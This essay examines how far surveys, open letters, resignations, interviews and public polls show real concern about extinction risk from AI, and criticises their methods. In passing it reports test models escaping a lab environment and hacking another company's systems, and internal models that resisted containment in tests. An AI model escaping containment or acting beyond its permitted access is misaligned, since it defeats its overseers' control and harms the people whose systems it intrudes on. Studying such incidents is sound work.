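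This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance that they would turn out extremely badly if they did. The researcher thinks the overall risk from such machines is 0.5%, but enters 5% in the survey. The three questions about extinction did not include this assumption. They were only about "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems", and their median answers were no lower. Respondents might have carried the assumption over from earlier in the survey, but the wording did not require it.

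Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how or when it would happen, or what the AI could do. Without those details, respondents have little to base a probability on.

Grace answers that the survey focused less on extinction than people think. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Grace's more fundamental argument is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried. If that were true, the public could take comfort from it, and asking researchers is the obvious way to find out. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it does not answer van Erven's objection, which could be met by describing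 the scenarios more fully.

### Framing effects

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. AI Impacts found a very large one in its own results. One group of respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047, while another gave a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation only by 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

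The two sets of questions also differed in other ways. Respondents in the occupations group first had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps people find it harder to imagine replacing a surgeon than automating an abstract "task". Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems big enough to justify a 69-year gap between the forecasts.

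Forecasts also depend on whether respondents estimate years or probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They gave the other half a set of years and asked how likely the milestone was by each. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance after 17 years, and the second group's after 34.

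The extinction questions look steadier, since four versions produced medians of 5%, 5%, 5% and 10%. But all four asked for a percentage, and the answer format may matter more than the wording. Grace and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues that asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in different ways. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower, which is roughly the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

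Grace doubts that AI researchers would react so strongly. Nobody seems to have repeated the result, and it isn't obvious that the lower numbers are better. Researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines, and had presumably come across other unlikely dangers, gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. But people often think a lot about a danger because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, which weakens this last argument. Someone would have to try the "1 in X" format on AI researchers to settle the question.

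Another problem is that "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers more than extinction. Grace lists this as one of the survey's real weaknesses, noting that some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments and that extinction may account for only a small share of the 5%. A headline about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstates the respondents' answers.

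Survey results can also be misreported even when the question is clear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute presented this as a 23% chance of the scenario. But an expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that description and still be certain that those panelists would be wrong. Critics objected, and the institute corrected its report, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

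### Round numbers and quick answers

A person with no settled opinion might type 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows". Joshua Blake, another commenter on Grace's 2024 post, suspected this and treated the 5% median as an upper limit on what researchers believe. Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would more naturally type 0 or 1. It would also be strange for 5% to mean a tiny chance when so many other respondents wrote 10% or 50% and apparently meant it.

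Grace's reply counts against reading 5% as practically zero, but 5% could still mean "somewhere between 1% and 10%". The answers are probably no more precise than that. The team expected the median respondent to need 16 minutes for the whole survey. The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which was about as long, asked people simply to "give us your current best guesses". In the 2023 data, 206 of 2,752 people gave at least one set of forecasts in which a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later year than by an earlier one. That is impossible, so Grace and colleagues excluded those answers.

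Christiano reads Grace's results as showing that typical machine-learning researchers have not thought seriously about the long-term effects of AI, but find a range of bad outcomes plausible when asked. Christiano considers this lack of thought a bigger complication than participation bias. Dietterich, who is on the other side of the argument, also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully. If Christiano and Dietterich are right, the 5% is mostly a first impression. It shows that researchers don't find the idea absurd, but is weak evidence of what they would conclude after a week of study.

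### Sponsorship

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the survey. Open Philanthropy supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential risk from AI. Scientific American reported that such links had led some researchers to suspect that the movement had influenced the questions.

Grace replied that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so the team had little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, who each received $50 or an equivalent reward. The team spent over $100,000 to get a more representative sample, which would be an odd choice if it wanted a biased one. Grace also told Scientific American about having written a piece on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

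The funders could hardly have altered the answers. The team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised data, so anyone can redo the calculations. Sponsorship may have had more influence on the choice of subject, since a team with other backers might never have asked about extinction. Researchers' own views can also affect what a survey asks. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, think policymakers should spend less time speculating about future risks, and their survey did not ask for the probability of extinction.

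### Is it 3% or 5%?

The UCL survey has a larger participation problem than the survey it criticises, because the team analysed responses from only about 4% of the authors it invited. The published response rate of 7.6% includes everyone who started the survey. Respondents were unpaid, the questions were only in English, and O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection. Grace adds that they report no attempt to measure it.

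About 126 people named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the worst case, none of the other researchers invited would have done so, and the share would be roughly one in 790. That figure is also absurd, and the 7% from the AI Impacts survey is no more credible.

O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question over asking for probabilities, but their question has its own bias. Asking what "most worries you" assumes that something does. The main problem is that a question with room for one worry measures which worry people put first, and the result is often quoted as if it measured what they believe.

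If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 5% chance, 97 of them might still worry most about something nearer or more certain, such as fraud, lost jobs or fake news, while three worried most about extinction. AI Impacts would correctly report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would correctly report that 3% named existential risk.

If 97 of another 100 researchers were sure that AI will never cause extinction and the other three were sure that it will, the UCL team would get 3% again, but the AI Impacts median would drop to zero. The UCL result is therefore consistent with every researcher seeing a real risk or almost none seeing one, so it can't show that researchers reject the case for AI safety.

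AI Impacts let respondents rate eleven scenarios separately, without having to choose between them. One was a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals incorrectly. Grace and colleagues report that, for each scenario, over 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. That is around ten times the share of UCL respondents who named existential risk when they could give only one worry, though the samples differ.

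The low ranking gives some reason to doubt that researchers really believe the 5%. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake news, and many respondents probably do not think about extinction from one month to the next. But few people rank their worries by multiplying probabilities by deaths. Most drivers would admit to some chance of a fatal crash, and many of them worry more about the cost of repairs. The 5% also includes outcomes in which humanity loses power and nobody dies, so 400 million is too high.

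### What survives the objections

About 1,600 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That is enough to refute the claim that nobody who understands AI takes the danger seriously, whatever the majority who didn't respond to the survey think.

It is harder to say whether worried researchers are a majority of the field. With Christiano's factor of 1.5, the true share would be 48% if they were more likely than others to respond to the survey and 67% if they were less likely. It is safe to say that a large share of AI researchers are worried, and likely but not certain that most are.

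The UCL finding that few researchers rank existential risk first is also reliable. Even if those who rank it first had been a third as likely to answer as everyone else, their true share would be only about 10%. Comparisons within a survey are even more reliable, as Christiano points out under Grace's post, because participation bias has less effect on differences between questions or years. We can be fairly confident that researchers worry more about misinformation than about losing control of AI, and that between 2022 and 2023 they came to expect powerful AI sooner.

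The exact numbers are the least reliable part of the results. Two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much trust. Nobody has yet tested whether the 5% figure would change if the question were asked in a different format. Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks they should prompt more careful study of the problem.

### A better survey

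A smaller survey with a higher response rate would probably be better. Suppose a team drew 1,000 names at random from the AI Impacts list and followed up until 700 had answered. If 58% of the 700 gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, the true share among the 1,000 would lie between 41% and 71%, whatever the other 300 thought. That range is much narrower than 9% to 94%, and the smaller sample would add an error of only about four percentage points. The random draw matters because experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than the rest, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns about its own participants.

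Reaching a 70% response rate would be difficult. In a 2023 trial, AI Impacts got a substantially higher response rate from researchers it offered $50 than from those it offered nothing. But when Grace tried $100 the previous year, the response rate if anything went down, according to Grace's reply to a commenter. Grace has since proposed paying some people far more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ. Phone calls and personal requests from colleagues might work better than money.

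The team could also improve its questions. It should ask the same people for a probability of catastrophe and for their greatest worry, which would settle the dispute over the 3% and 5% figures. It should ask whether they think machines will ever surpass people at everything before asking what would happen next, and it should ask about extinction and loss of power separately. Half of the respondents could answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X". Mitchell complained that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics. That omission is also easy to fix, provided that the team reports the answers of researchers from those conferences separately.

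Dietterich wants funders to pay for careful research on each risk instead of collecting guesses. A survey could do some of this by paying a random subset of respondents for a full day, giving them the best arguments on both sides, and asking for their reasons and then their estimates again. Ideally, AI Impacts and the UCL team would write the questions together and agree on what each possible result would mean before seeing any answers.

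## What do open letters, resignations and interviews add?

Few people at frontier labs appear in the broad surveys, and the newest published answers to the extinction questions date from 2023. Open letters, resignations and interviews partly fill both gaps, because many come from people inside the labs and some are only weeks old. They also often include reasons, which a percentage estimate does not. But the speakers chose themselves or were chosen by a journalist or researcher, so readers can't tell from these sources how common an opinion is.

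### Three public statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing committed them to very little, because the statement didn't propose a way to reduce the risk, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

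The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has asked for more. In March 2023 it called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. No major lab paused. In October 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Over 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The three chief executives who had signed the 2023 sentence did not sign this call. Most of the signers were not AI researchers, so the total is not evidence of what researchers think.

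The third statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has been signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, up from 1,134 on its release on 28 July. They asked the US government to support international work on the methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

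The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Google's vice president for AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, and stresses that the signers are not asking anyone to pause or slow down now. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The timing probably helped the organisers, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company's systems.

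Amodei therefore signed a one-sentence statement that required nothing of Anthropic, didn't sign a call to ban what Anthropic is trying to build, and then signed a request for ways to slow AI development that somebody might use later. A company head would do the same whether he feared both the technology and falling behind or wanted to look responsible while giving up little, so the signatures alone don't show which motive Amodei had.

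### Why signatures do not give a percentage

The organisers have not published how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign it, so the 1,171 signatures can only be expressed as a percentage of the companies' total staff.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff at more than 5,000 in November 2026. If every signer had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up roughly 23% of the company. They were spread over several companies, so the share of Anthropic's staff who signed must be well below that, unless the company was much smaller in July. Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet employ more than 200,000 people between them, and including them all lowers the signers' share to about half a percent. But most of those people sell advertising, run data centres or work on products far from frontier AI, and nobody would expect them to sign. The useful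 denominator would be the number of technical staff who work on frontier models, but no published count seems to exist. The signers would be 12% of that group if it numbered 10,000, or 6% if it numbered 20,000.

Even the right headcount would not explain why the others did not sign. Some presumably think the danger is imaginary. Others may never have seen the letter, may avoid signing anything political, or may dislike the idea of asking the US government. Some people also don't sign a letter because they find it too weak. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that the companies exaggerate how far they are trapped in a race, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, 2026). An employee who agreed with Irving might refuse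 to sign a request that assumes no company can slow down alone. A count of signatures would not distinguish this employee from a colleague who thinks nothing is wrong.

Either side can also easily collect a thousand signatures. In July 2023 the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it. So many people work with computers that either letter could have drawn ten times as many signatures without representing a majority of them.

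The reasons for signing vary as well. Of the 1,171 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 76 added a personal comment. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race towards self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on coordination. Dawn Song of Meta pointed to AI agents that can already find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people had better be deliberate about how they introduce it. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, wanted an effort backed by the United States for the sake of the free world's liberties and everyone's prosperity. Gao accepts the case for AI safety, but someone who thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI was close to zero could have written Weidinger's or Ryan's comment.

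Still, all 1,171 signed a text that describes a "real risk" of AI development outrunning human control, which is considerably more specific than the 2023 sentence. At a minimum, well over a thousand people at frontier companies, including some who are in charge of the research, are willing to say publicly that humans could lose control. The concern is therefore not confined to outsiders or safety teams.

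A lab could find out much more by running an anonymous poll of its own staff and publishing the response rate with the answers.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Resigning from a well-paid job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter that one's employer has endorsed, because the person who resigns gives up a good deal and signing such a letter involves almost no sacrifice.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought Anthropic was hurrying to get there first because it saw itself as the only responsible lab.

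Shaya Zarkesh, who led an internal research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left at about the same time and later gave a similar account. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes Anthropic's staff and leaders as sincerely altruistic. Zarkesh thinks this is part of the problem, because people who believe their own company is the safest have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. Zarkesh left partly because of doubts about whether Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

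This is a complaint about how a company makes decisions, and a person could share it while giving extinction a 1% chance. A resignation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone has a high P(doom). A decision to stay is even harder to interpret. Zarkesh notes that few leave Anthropic, but an employee might stay because they disagree with Coxon, want the money, or believe a worried person does more good inside the company.

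In the most quoted claim, Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who express fear in private choose milder words for the press. One departing employee's account is weak evidence of what thousands of colleagues believe, but it was public, so they could answer it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from the following days, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and wrote that Coxon was correct. The same week, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported a statement by Paul Christiano. Later in September, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate in a video for the non-profit Palisade Research, which The Jerusalem Post described.

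| Who | Event | Estimate | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | At least 10% | None reported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction | 10% is reasonable | None reported |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | "Meaningful risk" | The very near term |
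| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Literal extinction | Does not know | None |

The figures are less extraordinary than the reaction to them suggested. Four or five in every ten researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had already given at least a 10% chance to a comparable outcome. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than theirs because it covers only ten years and counts only everyone dying, not a permanent loss of power. It is still milder than a quick reading of Coxon might suggest. Hubinger agrees that AI could kill everyone, but someone could give that figure and still think it probably won't.

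Christiano had already published a 22% estimate for an AI takeover in 2023, so the new part of his warning was the timing. He moved the danger from some point after the arrival of powerful AI to "the very near term", which changes an important part of his forecast even if his overall probability has stayed the same.

These statements were not independent of one another. Hubinger replied to Coxon within 90 minutes of the original post, and Wolfe replied to Hubinger. Zeteo set out to list experts who were warning about AI, so its list of nine could not have included anyone who thought Coxon was wrong. Palisade, which works on AI safety, gathered its videos for a project meant to help worried insiders reach the public.

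Several of the speakers also work on safety, and their colleagues tend to as well. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone, and added that preventing this had been Turner's job. Anna Wang of Anthropic called the worry common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, without giving numbers. Coxon's account is more informative because pretraining researchers make the models more capable, and companies don't hire them for their concern about AI.

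### Unnamed staff, and researchers who reject the alarm

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

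Anonymous sources can speak more freely, which is an advantage when employers are this secretive, but readers cannot tell whether "many" means thirty people or a thousand, or how many of them work with the models in question. Nolan's account of strain on Anthropic's safety culture rests on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, which has more than 5,000 people. Five people can reliably describe an event they saw, but they are much less reliable on the mood of a whole company, particularly when three of them have left. The Axios report is strongest where it describes something specific, such as models that resisted containment in tests, because the companies could deny it and outsiders might one day be able to check it.

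Some well-known researchers have rejected the alarm just as openly. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he disagrees with both of them about the danger. He told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "preposterously ridiculous". Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, once compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. These remarks are older than the 2026 warnings and, like them, show only that a very able person holds the view, or held it at the time.

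This kind of evidence is lopsided, and collecting more of it won't fix that. A researcher who thinks the danger is serious may resign in protest, and newspapers will report it, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary has no such reason to resign, and staying in a job isn't news. Dramatic testimony would therefore come mostly from worried employees even if they were a small minority.

### What interviews can show

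In a long conversation, an interviewer can ask which step of an argument someone rejects, and why. Vael Gates did this in February and March 2022 with 97 AI researchers, most of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Gates described the problem of building AI that does what its makers intend, went through the argument from instrumental convergence, and asked for reactions. About three quarters of the researchers expected something like AGI to arrive eventually, but they were split on whether either argument worked. These proportions are now out of date because the interviews took place before ChatGPT. The conversations are still useful for showing that two people could doubt the arguments for different reasons, one because they thought such machines would never exist and another because they thought people would supervise them.

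*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, usually because they thought it would speed up every other danger. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

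The 80% figure describes the study's participants and is not an estimate for AI researchers in general. The team invited 182 people, and 14% accepted, about the same share as responded to the AI Impacts survey. It found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar phrases, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, so most participants probably had an unusual interest in the subject. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories for its charts. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

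Sixteen participants also expressed doubts about explosive growth, for reasons such as limits on computing power or a lack of good data. Since 20 of the 25 participants ranked the automation of AI research among the worst risks, at least 11 of them must have shared these doubts. A questionnaire might have recorded those people as worried or as sceptical, depending on the question. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

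Frontier-lab researchers mostly saw a clear path from today's coding tools to automated research. Academics were more divided, and several thought major obstacles remained. Both groups were very small, and each had exceptions. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected change to be gradual. Ten months after the interviews, the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the leading companies thought automated AI research could be close. This fits what the lab researchers had expected, but the signers were also lab employees.

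### Pressure to speak and pressure to keep quiet

What people say about AI risk depends partly on the professional consequences. Participants interviewed by Field and colleagues described nearly opposite pressures in AI labs and universities. A lab researcher was impressed that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said that someone at a university who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics also feared for their funding, and a professor said that academics who don't criticise an idea may seem not to know enough. An alarmed lab employee and a sceptical professor may therefore each be saying what their colleagues approve of.

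Labs also have a commercial reason to encourage talk of an intelligence explosion, because it implies that their products will soon be immensely powerful. Some of the participants made this point, and critics go further and call the warnings marketing. This incentive explains the statements of September 2026 less well. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, which would be a strange way to market the company weeks before a stock market listing. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, offered to give up all of their shares in exchange for a 1% better chance of survival. Nobody can take up that offer, so it is weaker evidence of sincere concern than a resignation would be.

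Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reports. A company can be sued for misleading investors, which may make the warning more credible but also encourages lawyers to list every danger they can think of, including remote ones. The warning shows that the company thought the risk worth disclosing, but not how likely it considers the risk.

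Other pressures discourage employees from speaking. In the videos collected by Palisade, staff said that labs celebrate the people who build new models more than those who urge caution. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection for people who warn about AI, and several signed anonymously.

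On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

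Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Either way, the dismissals could make opinion inside the labs harder to measure. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. Even employees who don't believe the researchers' account may decide that emailing an outside evaluator is no longer worth the risk. If fewer people at OpenAI voice concern in the coming year, they may have become less worried or only more careful about what they say.

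## Do people who use AI share the concern?

Pollsters rarely survey AI users as a separate group. They survey the general public, which now includes many AI users. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026 for the non-partisan Pew Research Center, found that 49% use AI chatbots and 24% use them every day. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reported on a survey from that summer, in which 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI daily. The second survey counted anyone who had ever tried a tool, and its online sample was not random, which may explain much of the gap. National polls like these mix people who use AI every day with people who have never used it, so their headline figures can't show what users think.

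### Is AI moving too fast?

Most Americans think so, whoever asks them. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared five national polls from 2026:

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What respondents had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
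| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US AI companies should stop or slow down developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or move faster | 77% slow down or stop |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
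| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac polled about a week apart and got results 22 points apart, probably because they worded their questions differently. Quinnipiac's options to stop or slow included the condition "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes both sound temporary and sensible, and 30% chose to stop. CBS included no condition, and 12% chose to stop. The 12% figure better estimates how many people want a halt with no end date.

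AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its 64% is almost the same as the 63% who told Pew in February, seven months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, that AI was advancing too quickly. The two polls are too different to show whether concern rose or fell in between, so the similar figures do not establish that September's warnings changed nobody's mind. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, but 16% of Pew's respondents answered "not sure". Among those with an opinion, Pew's figure was 75%.

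Many Democrats and Republicans worry about the pace of AI development, but the concern is more common among Democrats. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that development was too fast. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Even so, the public as a whole seems more likely to want a slower pace than AI researchers were in 2023, when 35% of them preferred one.

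### Will AI destroy humanity?

The claim that most Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity comes from a poll conducted on 23–27 October 2025. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered "very likely" and 34% "somewhat likely", or 53% combined (figures are rounded).

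The other answers make this figure hard to take literally. Of the respondents, 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% called both predictions likely. They may have used "likely" to mean a serious possibility rather than "more probable than not", in which case the 53% doesn't show that most Americans expect to be destroyed. The published results for this question also contain no "not sure" answers, although 13% of the same people gave that answer when asked whether AI would be good or bad for humanity.

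In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public's median estimate was only a 35% chance of an AI disaster far smaller than the destruction of humanity by the end of 2050. People who believed that AI would probably destroy humanity should have given a higher estimate, unless they expected that to happen well after 2050.

Later polls worded the question differently. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which together make the headline figure of 73%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be concerned. A POLITICO poll from 13–15 September, reported in the blog SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), asked people to rate the risk instead. In that poll, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced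 AI would someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

The concern predates the warnings of 2026. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of adult citizens were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. An earlier version of the question assumed that AI could do this, and the result hardly changed when YouGov reworded it. AI ranked only fifth among the poll's nine possible causes of extinction.

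Many of these people are more concerned about humans misusing AI than about AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

### Worries people raise themselves

All of these results measure prompted worry, meaning that a pollster names a danger and the respondent agrees that it is worrying. People are much less likely to bring up losing control of AI unprompted.

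Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, asked 5,023 US adults in June 2025 to rate AI's risks for society. The 57% who rated them high explained why in their own words. The most common reason, given by 27% of this group, was that AI erodes human skills and relationships, for instance by making people lazy. False information was mentioned by 18%, people's ability to control AI by 17%, and crime and other malicious uses by 11%.

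Of the 57% of adults who rated the risks high, 17% mentioned control, which is just under 10% of all adults. Even that figure overstates support for the case for AI safety, because the category was broad. As an example, Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties who feared that society would be too slow to regulate AI. A person could fear that without imagining a machine that resists correction. AI researchers also put existential risk well down the list when they answered in their own words, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers and the public rank AI's risks in much the same way.

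Pew asked only for the main reason, so the answers can leave out people's other fears, as in the UCL survey. The answers also predate the public warnings of September 2026 by more than a year.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his first concern was jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, in which he said robots "came back and killed everybody", and said that people relate to the film (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). If a pollster asked Theusch about extinction, he might well say he was worried, but if asked for his greatest worry, he would name the threat to jobs from self-driving trucks.

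### Do heavy users worry less?

The Rutgers survey of 5,154 US adults, which ran from 5 July to 1 August 2026, provides the most direct comparison. Half of all respondents said they were worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. That implies about 51% among everyone else, so daily users were almost as likely to be worried as other respondents. The question was about AI in general, so the groups may have different worries, such as job loss for daily users and extinction for non-users.

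BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025) reports that heavier users are more likely to consider AI helpful. This is consistent with the Rutgers result, since a person can find AI helpful and still fear what it will become.

Younger adults are more likely than older adults to use ChatGPT, and also more likely to expect AI to harm society. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, twice the share among older people. 48% of adults under 30 expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 or over. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes to AI had cooled, most of all among young adults.

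Americans have become more negative about AI as more of them have used it. In the Rutgers surveys, the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and August 2026, and the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56% the year before.

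None of this shows whether using AI makes people more or less worried. People who already liked AI may use it more, which would hide any alarm that use creates. Young people may be gloomier because they have whole careers ahead of them. To find out, researchers would have to give chatbots to a random half of a group of non-users and compare the two halves some months later.

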